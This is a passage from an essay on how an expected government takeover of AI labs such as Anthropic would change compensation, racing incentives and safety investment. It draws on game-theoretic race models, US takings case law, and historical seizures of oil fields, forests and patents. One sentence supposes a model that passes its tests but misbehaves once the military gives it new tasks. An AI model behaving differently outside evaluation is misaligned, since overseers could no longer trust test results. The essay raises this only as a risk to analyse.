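All this assumes that the state buys the whole company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests it might need to buy much less. He begins with a company that has 100 million shares at $2 each. The state could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and still choose the board.

Control costs less than that at many technology companies, because a holder's share of the votes can exceed their share of the stock. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and has 61 percent of the votes. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26 percent of the company's stock but appoints the whole board. Anthropic's plan for its public listing goes further, with two special shares that have no claim on its profits. One, held by a trust, appoints a majority of the directors. The other, held by a company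 belonging to the founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes.

Whoever held both shares would run Anthropic, which has a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual federal spending. Porcaro thinks the government would have to pay something for the shares, since control of the company is clearly valuable, but possibly far less than $1.4 trillion. For example, if a private buyer would pay 5 percent of the company's value for control alone, the government would owe $70 billion.

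The other shareholders would keep their shares. He thinks they might have a surprisingly weak case, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors may pursue its stated mission at the expense of profit, and its prospectus warns that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests. Investors who bought shares on those terms would find it harder to object if a new holder of the same powers exercised them.

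Porcaro concedes several objections. The approach is new, and a court might be skeptical of it. Nobody can say what a judge would consider just compensation for the two shares. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave and the market would react. The other shareholders would have a stronger claim if the state shut the company down than if it kept the business running much as before. A president acting alone would also face the *Youngstown* problem. He does not expect any of this soon.

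*Pewee Coal* may give shareholders a better argument than he allows. The Court found a taking even though the mine's owners kept their title, because the government had possession and operating control. A judge could reason that a state that directs a lab's research has taken the lab, regardless of what it bought. The government would reply that it had not occupied anything and was only voting its shares. On that view, Anthropic's investors would still own everything they had bought, because their shares never gave them control.

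If Porcaro is right, the structures that some labs adopted to protect their mission from investors also make them cheaper to seize. That should make a takeover more likely, because a price of $1.4 trillion is a deterrent. The owners' interests would also diverge, because investors would keep a claim on the profits of a company the state directs, while the founders would lose the control that gives them a say over AGI.

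### Control without payment

In 1942 a wartime agency ordered nonessential gold mines to stop operating so that workers and equipment could go elsewhere. The owners sued for compensation, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had never occupied or used the mines. They received nothing for the years of income they lost, unlike the coal company in *Pewee*, which was paid because officials had taken over its mine.

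A release ban resembles the order to the gold mines. Under the modern tests Musser describes, a rule counts as a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of a property, though judges disagree about whether this test applies to anything except land. Otherwise, courts weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and how closely the rule resembles an outright seizure. A lab that can still sell an earlier model, or use the blocked one for its own research, has not lost all use of its property. After the restrictions of 2026, a new investor would also find it difficult to claim that a ban was unexpected.

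Owners have an even weaker claim to payment in an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused payment for oil terminals in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Officials who erased a dangerous model's weights could cite that case, but would have to show that the danger was real and immediate.

A lab could also go uncompensated if the government took over one of its suppliers. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of steel plate. A customer named Omnia had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price, and in 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. Labs rent much of their computing power under long contracts. If the government took over a cloud company's data centers for a national project, it would have to pay the cloud company, but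 a lab that had reserved the machines might get nothing, as Omnia did.

Finally, officials can get a company's consent. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the Trump administration's method of acquiring stakes, through subsidies and regulatory pressure, is open to legal challenge but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. Rozenshtein argues that a DPA threat credible enough to change a company's behavior never has to survive in court. Owners who agree to a merger under such pressure, as in the "voluntary" merger Aschenbrenner predicts, would probably get whatever they negotiated and have little claim to more.

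### Full payment and the race

*The Taking of Land*, a 1984 paper by Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro, showed that full compensation can lead owners to invest too much in property the state is likely to take. Suppose a landowner can spend 25 on a building worth 100 or 100 on one worth 200, and there is an even chance that the state will demolish it for a road. The small building has an expected value of 50, for a net gain of 25, while the large one has an expected value of 100, which only covers its cost. But an owner who will receive the full value either way gains 75 from the small building and 100 from the large one, and so builds the large one. A fixed payment that did not depend on the building would lead the owner to choose the small one.

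The economists still saw a reason for states to pay compensation. A government that considers only its own budget will take too much if taking is free, and having to pay restrains it.

Unlike a building on the route of a road, a lab would have produced something the state wants to use, so less of the spending would be wasted and the result applies less strongly. But labs in a race already have a reason to overspend, and they would still have it under a takeover if the state paid the winner the market value of its lead. Paying every lab the same amount, fixed in advance, would weaken that reason, as it would in a merger.

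Refunding research costs, as awards under the 1946 act partly could, would calm the race less than its low price suggests. In the contest model's example, where there is an even chance that the state seizes only the winner, a promise to refund the winner's costs leads each firm to spend 12. The refund then costs the state 12, but a flat payment would have to be 36 to lead firms to spend as much.

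Under American law, the government would have to pay for the leading lab if it took it over, but it could probably stop the other labs from training new models without paying them. In the contest model, this makes firms race harder if the winner's owners receive more than 80 percent of the prize, and less hard if they receive less than that. A lab therefore has more reason to hurry if its lawyers expect a generous settlement. *Cors*, *Kimball Laundry* and Porcaro's route through the control shares all lower the payment, possibly to well below 80 percent.

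## Would firms that expect a takeover take less care over safety?

A lab's speed and its care over safety are separate choices. A lab that expects to lose its winnings to a takeover may buy fewer chips and still skip safety tests to keep level with a rival. A lab can also increase both speed and care. In Gan's model, a rule that raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power leads the three labs to raise capability research too, from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but the faster race offsets part of the benefit of the extra safety work.

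### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of the trade-off that later work on AI races often cites. It has these parts:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds AGI first.
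- The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, which is plausible while nobody knows how hard AGI is to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it wins, its system is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

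s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.8, safety is 0.625 and the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent. With five such teams the chance is 75 percent. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 or less, they take every precaution.

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the example could see each other's capability, the chance of disaster would be about 59 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A government that tested every lab and let the results leak could therefore make disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where restraint is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's progress. Their firms watch each other and respond over time, while the teams in the older model choose their level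 of safety once. Labs that train a new model every few months are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

### If the same government will hold AGI whoever builds it

Teams cut corners on safety because they don't want to lose the race. If a team expects the same government to take AGI from whichever lab builds it, it has less reason to take risks to come first, because the government will end up with AGI whoever wins. This is an inference, since Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a takeover, but a later extension of their model supplies most of the mathematics.

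Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suppose that firms promise to give away a share τ of the winner's profits. They find that the promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how bad a firm thinks the recipient is, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The promise also makes the prize less valuable to everyone, but that alone doesn't change how careful firms are, for the same reason that an equal levy on every lab changes nothing in Gan's model.

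The same formula applies to a takeover if τ is the probability that the state takes AGI from the winner and d is how bad a firm thinks state control would be. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.8 and expect a takeover with probability 0.5. If they would be as happy with the state in charge as with themselves, enmity falls to 0.4 and they take every precaution. If they consider state control half as bad as a disaster, safety rises to about 0.94, from 0.625 without an expected takeover. If they consider it as bad as a disaster, safety stays at 0.625.

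The teams may still care who advises or supplies the state, which weakens this argument. For example, the winner might run the system for the government while the loser has no role. To allow for this, let W be the value the winner expects and L the value a loser expects, as in the contest model. Enmity is then 1 − L/W, so care depends on the ratio of the two values, while spending in the contest model depends on their difference. The next table applies both rules to the earlier example of two firms, with an even chance of takeover and µ = 1.

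| What the firms expect the state to do | Value of winning | Value of losing | Spending per firm | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.63 | 38% |
| Seize the winner, pay its owners 40 and leave the loser alone | 70 | 20 | 12.5 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Keep the winner as a contractor worth 60 and shut the loser down | 80 | 10 | 17.5 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Pay the winner's owners 100 and shut the loser down | 100 | 10 | 22.5 | 0.56 | 44% |
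| Merge both firms and give each set of owners 60 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% |

When firms expect the winner to become a contractor, they spend less and take less care than they would without a takeover. An official who watched only their budgets would think the race had become less intense, although it had become more dangerous. This row is the most worrying because the contractor arrangement is closest to current American policy.

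A merger on equal terms does best on both counts, though the risk is exactly zero only because complete safety removes all risk in this model. The owners also gain. Before research costs, each firm expects 60 with the merger and 37.5 without a takeover, because a disaster often leaves it with nothing. Even a payment of about 32 to each set of owners would leave them no worse off than without a takeover. Bova and colleagues similarly find that a well-designed pledge can make firms both safer and richer, and that firms gain most from it when the race is most dangerous. However, firms choose whether to join a pledge and can negotiate its terms first.

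### Faults that the next owner inherits

Under the table's assumptions, the firm also loses the state's payment if there is a disaster. In practice, the government might pay when it takes the system, and the faults might appear years later. The firm would then have been paid whether or not it had been careful.

Suppose the state seizes the winner half the time and pays 40 at the handover, which the owners keep even if the system later fails. The winner now expects 50s + 20, because its payoff depends on safety only if it keeps the system. The loser still expects 20s. A small cut in safety brings a gain proportional to 30s + 20, the difference between winning and losing, and a loss proportional to 25. The two are equal when s is one sixth. Because the payment no longer depends on how well the system works, it raises the reward for winning but not for taking care, and this alone lowers safety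 from 0.70 to about 0.17.

The numbers are illustrative. The effect is limited because handing over the system would not free the former owners from the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. It is strongest for faults that appear slowly and that the former owners would survive, such as a hidden security flaw or a model that passes its tests but misbehaves when the military gives it new tasks.

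Firms that expected a takeover would probably continue some kinds of safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition makes AI companies invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident, because this work is hard to separate from making a better product. It also argues that they neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A lab that expected a takeover would still need reliable products for its current customers, but it would have less commercial reason to study how a model might fail after the handover, which is the kind of research labs may already neglect.

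Compensation at market value could give labs even less reason to look for faults. A willing buyer would pay less for a system with known faults, so finding a serious one just before a takeover would reduce the owners' compensation unless the lab could fix it in time. People selling houses have the same incentive not to look for defects. The effect on labs is conjecture, because courts have never had to value a frontier model.

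A state could limit any loss of care by paying the firm in stages, with later payments depending on how the system performed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar arrangement for private firms. A lab would deposit money before releasing AGI and lose the deposit if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The lab has to forfeit the money before any catastrophe because there might be nobody left to collect it afterwards. In the paper's model of two competitors, the deposit would have to be twice what a catastrophe would cost one of them to make a firm as cautious as society would want. No company could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still make firms wait longer. The paper's other remedy, which it treats as complementary, is to share the prize with the loser. A takeover could share the prize but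 remove the liability, so one effect could improve safety while the other worsened it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms' restraint depends on future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh find that it is easier to sustain when firms value the future highly. If firms expected that a takeover without compensation could come at any time, whatever they did, future income would count for less, which would also weaken this restraint. If they expected that only reckless progress could trigger a takeover, their restraint would be easier to sustain.

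### Would officials reward care?

A firm that hopes to work for the state has a reason to look safe if officials prefer safe suppliers. Suppose precautions slow a lab down, but officials' preference for careful labs offsets a tenth of that disadvantage. In the row where the winner becomes a contractor and the loser closes, this raises safety from 0.57 to about 0.63, roughly what the firms would choose without a takeover. If the preference offsets a quarter of the disadvantage, safety rises to 0.76. A fairly weak preference could therefore cancel the expected takeover's harm to safety, provided officials can tell real safety from good paperwork.

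It is unclear whether American officials have this preference. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over restrictions that the company considered safeguards and the military considered obstacles. A lab might respond to that dispute by removing restrictions instead of adding tests. However, six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which Gan describes as four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit speed. Gan concludes that the audits can lower risk by increasing safety work, but that each lab still gains as much as before from moving faster.

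Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China could cause a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. A domestic takeover would not end that contest. An American lab might stop caring which American company wins but could remain just as hostile to a Chinese project, and officials might choose their supplier with that rivalry in mind.

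In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even the state likely to win a race would do better to seek cooperation, because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI, and because a country can influence whether its opponent races. A government that accepted this argument could value a careful supplier over a fast one. Firms have to guess which view officials will hold when the takeover comes, and a firm that guesses wrong may prioritize speed when the government would have preferred care.

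A lab that expects an accident to trigger the takeover has a reason to hide accidents as well as to prevent them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that "warning shots" (disasters that people survive) will not slow the race, because the winner will still take nearly everything. This assumes that the prize stays the same after the accident. If a warning shot made a takeover likely, it would reduce the prize, and labs could respond to that threat even if the accident alone had not frightened them.

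### Racing for something firms would rather nobody built

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the worst a team can do is end up with nothing, but a firm's leaders could lose far more than the prize, including their lives. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a June 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, allows for this. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though the expected value is negative.

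A small example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 200 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent whoever wins. A firm that wins expects 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −80, while a firm that stays out and lets a rival win expects −120, because the disaster would hit it too. Winning leaves the firm better off by 40, so it races. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the paper, likewise reasons that firms exposed to the danger anyway may as well take part and hope to win.

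The policies the paper analyzes include consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public entry, but not seizure, though its reasoning still applies to seizure. If the state took the winner's prize half the time without paying, winning in the example would be worth −100 and losing would still be worth −120. Firms would keep racing unless the research cost them more than the expected advantage. Threatening to take the prize is therefore a weak way to stop firms that already race because they fear a rival will cause a disaster.

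The threat of a takeover could still change how carefully firms race. A seizure reduces the private prize but not the harm that a disaster would do to a firm's owners and staff, so safety should become more attractive relative to speed. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this happens once a disaster harms a firm beyond the loss of the prize. If the two firms in the table would each lose a further 20 in a disaster, they choose a safety level of 0.75 without a takeover, and 0.875 if they expect the state to take half of everything from both winner and loser. Without the further loss, the same levy would have no effect on safety. The calculation assumes that the firms still bear the full loss from a disaster, so it does not hold for faults that appear after a handover.

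The paper finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed, so consolidation can help safety. Similarly, in Gan's model, two racing labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while three labs put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent chance. But firms that expect the government to reduce their number may race beforehand to be among those that remain.

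Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. If the state diverted chips from private labs to its own project, it could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between a few labs more dangerous. Nobody knows whether the industry currently has more or fewer firms than the number above which extra resources raise the risk.

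If one firm credibly promises to go slower and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This may be partly why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to cut corners. For the same reason, a lab that fears a race might prefer a takeover that treats all labs alike.

In cautious public entry, a government starts or sponsors a developer that puts safety first. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could give the world a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to be more careful. Unlike in a takeover, the private labs keep what they win. A new project that was no more careful than the others would just add a competitor, which makes everyone less safe in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

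### Leaders who want influence more than money

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends treating the heads of AI companies as basically rational people who believe that whoever reaches AGI first will decide humanity's fate. To someone who believes this, money is a minor part of the prize, and a seizure takes away the main part, the power to decide that fate, even if the state pays the full market price.

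Their public statements fit this description. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's claim that he founded xAI to correct the faults of his competitors' systems. Such statements are convenient for people raising billions of dollars, so they are imperfect evidence of motive.

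The paper calls the extra reason to be first the "saviour premium". Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of D, and a leader believes that his own system would be safe with probability p and a rival's with a lower probability r. Winning then reduces his expected loss by D(p − r), which is the premium. If D is 200, p is 0.8 and r is 0.6, the premium is 40. A prize of 100, weighted by p, adds 80 and research costs subtract 10, so he values winning over losing at 110. The premium is largest for leaders who worry most about disaster and trust their rivals least, so they have the most reason to hurry.

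An uncompensated seizure would remove the 80 from the prize but not necessarily the premium. If the state ran whichever system came first, the leader would still want it to be his, and winning would still be worth 30 to him. He would race without financial reward to make sure that the government inherited the safer model. The premium disappears only if he believes that the state would bring either system up to the same standard. Winning would then be worth −10, and he would have no reason to keep racing. A government with a respected safety program of its own could therefore do more to discourage such leaders from racing than one that only threatened their shares.

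How a lab's leader reacts to an expected takeover depends on what he thinks he can still influence. One who believes the government will decide everything may quit, and his successor may care more about profit and less about disaster. Another may seek a role in the government's project, as an adviser, chief scientist or supplier, and run his lab to demonstrate either capability or trustworthiness, depending on which he thinks officials will reward.

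A lab leader who expected to lose control in two years might rush to train a powerful model with his own safeguards built in, and skip some of the testing needed to know whether they work. Until a takeover, he chooses what a model will refuse to do, which customers may use it and which research to publish, and some of those choices would be hard for a government to reverse.

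## What did firms in other industries do when they expected seizure?

No government has taken over an AGI project, but governments have taken or threatened to take forests, oil fields, patents and internet companies. Economists have measured how many of the owners responded. Some hurried to use up what they had, while others stopped investing or moved into a different line of business. None of them was racing for a prize like AGI, so the reasons for their responses are a better guide to how AI firms might behave than the size of those responses.

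### Emptying the field before the state arrives

In 1975 the economist Ngo Van Long asked how fast a company should empty an oil field that the state may nationalize at some unknown date. An owner who faces no such risk can treat oil in the ground as an investment, and will leave it there as long as its price rises at least as fast as the interest rate, r. If the annual risk of seizure is h, the owner will wait only if the price rises at a rate of at least r + h. A company that expects seizure therefore pumps more oil now.

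If the company is the only seller, pumping costs nothing and a 1 percent rise in price always cuts demand by ε percent, the company pumps at a yearly rate of ε(r + h) times the remaining oil, where r is its discount rate and h is the yearly risk of nationalization. With ε = 2, r = 0.04 and h = 0.1, the risk raises that rate from 8 to 28 percent, so half the oil is gone in two and a half years instead of nearly nine. The risk also makes the field worth 47 percent less to the company, which gives it much less reason to look for another.

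### Why owners cut forests but left oil wells undrilled

Long's company has already found its oil. A company that still has to pay for wells, pumps and pipelines faces a different decision, and Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, showed that the same risk can then have the opposite effect. (The *American Economic Review* published a later version in 2000.)

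Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and there is a 10 percent chance each year that the state takes everything. A dollar due next year is then worth about 86 cents today, compared with 95 cents without the risk. Consider a stand of trees that is worth $100 now and will be worth $110 in a year. Waiting is worth $104.80 today without the risk, so the owner waits, but only $94.30 with it, so the owner cuts the trees now. An oil well that costs $50 to drill and would pay $10 a year for ten years is worth $77 without the risk but only $47 with it, so the owner doesn't drill.

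Nobody can observe the probability of seizure directly, so Bohn and Deacon estimated it from political conditions. They first used 3,225 observations, each covering one country in one year, to see how investment varied with the type of government and the frequency of events such as revolutions, assassinations and constitutional changes. After allowing for income, schooling and trade, parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of their output than monarchies, a gap of about half the average investment rate. Each extra percentage point in the yearly chance of a revolution lowered investment by 0.14 points. Bohn and Deacon combined these estimates into an index of how secure ownership was in each country, then compared the index with what happened to oil and forests.

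Countries with more secure ownership drilled more. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly typical difference between countries, went with 46 percent more drilling. It also went with 25 percent faster production from known reserves, contrary to the usual belief that owners who fear seizure pump quickly. The usual belief did hold for forests. In 71 countries between 1980 and 1985, the same rise in security went with about 2.3 percentage points more forest growth or less forest loss, roughly half the average change.

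These comparisons are mostly between countries, and secure countries differ from insecure ones in many other ways. When Bohn and Deacon controlled for fixed differences between countries, the link between the index and oil was no longer statistically significant. Something else about secure countries could therefore explain part of the result, although the lost significance doesn't refute their explanation, because the index changes little within most countries.

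The rush that Long predicted appears in a few places. In separate estimates for 25 countries, oil production rose with risk in Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was especially insecure and changeable. It fell with risk in West Germany, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, and the other 18 countries showed no clear link. Countries with frequent assassinations and guerrilla warfare also pumped faster, although countries with insecure types of government pumped more slowly. Bohn and Deacon suggest that owners judge the safety of their equipment by the type of government, but take violence as a sign that they may soon lose the oil itself.

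### Is a frontier lab more like a forest or an oil field?

Building AGI looks much more like drilling for oil than like cutting trees, because a lab has to pay for chips, electricity and training runs before a new model earns anything. If the oil results applied to AGI, a lasting fear of seizure would lead labs and their suppliers to build fewer data centers, and progress would slow.

The effect could be weaker for AI labs than it was for oil companies, because chips become obsolete quickly. An asset that earns its returns sooner loses less of its value to the risk of a later seizure. In the example above, that risk takes 39 percent off the value of a well that produces income for ten years, but it would take 26 percent off the value of a machine that produces income for five.

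A lab's trained models, and the computers it has already paid for or promised to pay for, also resemble standing timber, because the lab can earn more from them at once by selling more access. But selling access to a model does not use it up, and the model loses value anyway as rivals release better ones. Labs already have little reason to save their models for later, so the fear of a takeover would hurry them less than it hurries a forest owner.

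A lab that rushes to earn revenue before a seizure could also delay AGI, because serving customers uses chips that its researchers need. Oil companies don't have this conflict because they pump and explore with different equipment.

The slowdown in oil reflects differences between countries that lasted for decades, long enough for owners to stop replacing worn-out equipment. A takeover and AGI may both be only two or three years away, in which case labs have already ordered many of the computers that will decide the race. Their immediate response would then matter more than their eventual one. The oil evidence supports the prediction of a smaller industry in the long run better than that of a slower race in the next two years.

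The owners in these studies also had no rival who could take the whole prize by finishing first. The estimates therefore show how insecure ownership affects what people do with their own property, but not how it affects the gap between what the winner and loser of a race receive.

### When states seize oil

Governments choose when to seize companies. In a summary for VoxEU, the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin counted 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil companies between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. They almost stopped in the 1980s and 1990s, when it was cheap, and began again when prices recovered. Seizures were also more common in countries where the government faced few checks on its power and, within a given country, when those checks had weakened.

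Private oil companies are usually more efficient than state-run ones, so a government could let them keep working and take a larger share when the price rises, instead of seizing them. But it cannot easily commit to not seizing them, because it both signs the contract and enforces it. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) argues that nationalization can therefore happen even though it is wasteful. For example, suppose that seizing a field would bring the state 80 at normal prices and 150 in a boom, and that the company's greater efficiency is worth 100 to the state over the following years. The state then leaves the company alone at normal prices and seizes the field in a boom.

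AGI would tempt a government to seize labs, much as an enormous rise in the price of oil would tempt it to seize oil companies. The temptation would be greatest just after a lab succeeded, so labs would be right to expect the chance of a takeover to depend on their own progress. The government would also have less reason to leave a lab in private hands for the sake of future efficiency if AGI could do the work of the people who built it. But American institutions are stronger than those of most countries that seized oil, and the owners in the data were foreigners, who have no vote. Schneier and Sanders propose the opposite timing for AI, in which the state steps in when investors have lost interest.

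Oil companies reacted differently to the same threat. In 2007 ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips abandoned projects in Venezuela worth billions of dollars, while Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron gave the state oil company control and stayed. In Russia, a state environmental agency threatened to withdraw Shell's license for the Sakhalin-2 field, and Shell sold half of the project plus one share to the state-controlled company Gazprom. Most of these companies preferred a smaller share under state control to leaving, perhaps because they had already spent money on the projects. Labs might behave similarly under soft nationalization.

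One seizure may also encourage others. Mahdavi (2014) argues that nationalizing oil becomes much easier for a government as more countries do it. Only a few countries have frontier labs, so a seizure by one government would do little to encourage other governments. But it could encourage the same government to seize another lab, since officials who have restricted one company's models have a precedent for restricting another's.

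### The bargain after the money is spent

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has invested, a pattern that became known as the obsolescing bargain. Suppose a mine costs 100 to build, then costs 10 a year to run and brings in 40 a year. Before building it, the company will accept only terms that would repay the 100. Once the mine exists, the company will keep running it for anything above 10 a year, because closing it would not bring the 100 back. The state can then demand most of the 30 a year left after running costs. A company that foresees this may not build the mine.

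*Profit Sharing under the Threat of Nationalization* (Di Corato, 2010) treats nationalization as an option held by the state, much like an investor's right to buy a share at a fixed price. The state can wait and nationalize when doing so pays best. The company cannot recover its initial spending, so it has to account for that option before investing.

A lab should lose its bargaining power more slowly than a mine owner does. Its data centers are as hard to move as a mine, but its researchers can leave, and without their work its models fall behind within months. The state therefore has to keep offering terms that make further work worthwhile. If AI could do the research itself, the state would need the weights and the computers but not the staff, and the lab could lose most of its bargaining power in a few months. A lab that expected this would want to settle terms with the government before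 it built such an AI, while officials still needed its staff.

### Losing patents to rivals

During the First World War, the US Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice of November 1918, Congress extended the act to confiscate all such patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed German chemical patents to American firms at less than the market price.

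*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used nearly 129,000 American patents from 1875 to 1939 to compare 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms had licensed at least one German patent with about 6,900 in which they had not. American inventors went on to patent about 20 percent more in the licensed fields. French inventors, who could not get licenses, showed no such increase, which makes it less likely that the American increase came from these fields becoming more promising for everyone.

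The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, partly because a patent leaves out much of what its owner knows. In a 1923 court case, a chemist trained at Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent. The German firm BASF had omitted crucial details of its ammonia process from its patent application, and American firms needed almost a decade to copy the process.

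A government that seized a lab's weights would do better than those American firms at first, because the weights are a complete working model. But it would have much the same difficulty training the next model without the lab's researchers. A lab that expects a seizure therefore has a reason to write down as little as possible, though BASF was probably protecting itself from competitors rather than the American government.

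The effect on the German owners is more relevant to the race. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) collected 79,591 chemical patents granted by the German patent office, from applications filed between 1900 and 1930, and sorted them into 212 fields. In the fields where Americans had licensed German inventors' work, those inventors applied for about three more patents a year than the trend elsewhere would suggest, an increase of 28 percent. If losing patents discouraged research, they should have applied for fewer.

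Some of the new patents may have been minor ones that firms used to block competitors. Germany charged high fees to keep a patent in force, so Baten and colleagues separately counted the patents that owners had renewed for at least five years, and these rose by 17 percent. The 50 firms that had lost patents to American licensees increased their patenting in the affected fields by 91 percent relative to other German firms. That figure falls to 35 percent if the data stop in 1924, before the largest firms joined the IG Farben cartel, but the shorter period may also miss delayed effects.

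American firms mostly licensed patents for dyes and explosives, where German producers had too much capacity after the war and so had less reason to invent. This suggests that the true effect of licensing was, if anything, larger than estimated. The increase in invention was strongest in fields that had previously had little competition. A firm that had dominated its field now had to worry about American rivals, and could stay ahead by inventing more.

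The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule that made the leading lab share its models or methods with other labs. Such a rule could speed up the race even though it would take part of the leader's prize, because it would also bring rivals closer, and firms in the contest model spend more when they are evenly matched. If sharing turned 80 to 20 odds into even odds, both firms would spend more unless the rule also shrank the prize by more than 36 percent.

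Both patent studies measure behavior after a seizure, which can differ from behavior before one. By the early 1920s the German firms knew what they had lost, and they still had their German patents and could go on inventing. A firm expecting a seizure doesn't know what it will lose, and may hold back an invention that the state would take. The same firm might work harder after the seizure to recover its lead. German firms did resume patenting in the United States in the 1920s, even though the government there had confiscated their US patents.

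### Inventions that the state locked away

Secrecy orders, which block a patent and forbid disclosure, had a more lasting effect. During the Second World War the American patent office issued about 11,200 of them under a forerunner of today's law, covering roughly one application in 25. The inventions included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Gross's summary of his research notes that in the ten fields with the most orders, more than half of new applications became secret at the height of the war. The government lifted nearly all the orders in November 1945.

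Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found government records of 8,475 of the patent applications that the US patent office ordered secret during World War II. He calculated the share of each firm's wartime applications in each field that were ordered secret, then compared the firm's patenting before and after the war. Firms with a higher share in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and they stayed away until at least 1960. Firms that had worked in only one area of technology were more likely than diversified firms to stop patenting altogether.

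A firm whose invention was under a secrecy order could not sell it openly while the order lasted, and might never earn back its research costs. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that first appeared in patent applications during the war. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary applications turned up in the catalogs, but almost none of those from secret applications did in 1944 and 1946. The difference later disappeared.

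The retreat came mainly from small firms and from firms without government research contracts. Gross can't be certain they invented less, because some may have turned to trade secrets, which don't appear in patent records. He thinks it more likely that they cut or redirected their research, since a switch to trade secrets should have been most common among large firms, and large firms reacted least. At a meeting in August 1945, several officials worried that a peacetime version of the program would lead inventors to keep their work secret.

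Firms stayed away long after the orders had ended, which is the closest any of the historical studies comes to measuring an expectation. They may have feared new orders, especially after Congress made the program permanent in 1951, or they may have found it too expensive to return to a field they had left. The patent data can't separate the two explanations.

If AI developers reacted the same way, small companies and those without government contracts would leave when they expected state control, while large companies and contractors would stay. The race would have fewer competitors, and the government would have more influence over those that remained. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the firms that worked in a single area because, unlike Google, they have no other large business to turn to. But they are much larger than the firms that left, and the military already wants what they make.

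### A chill on Chinese startups

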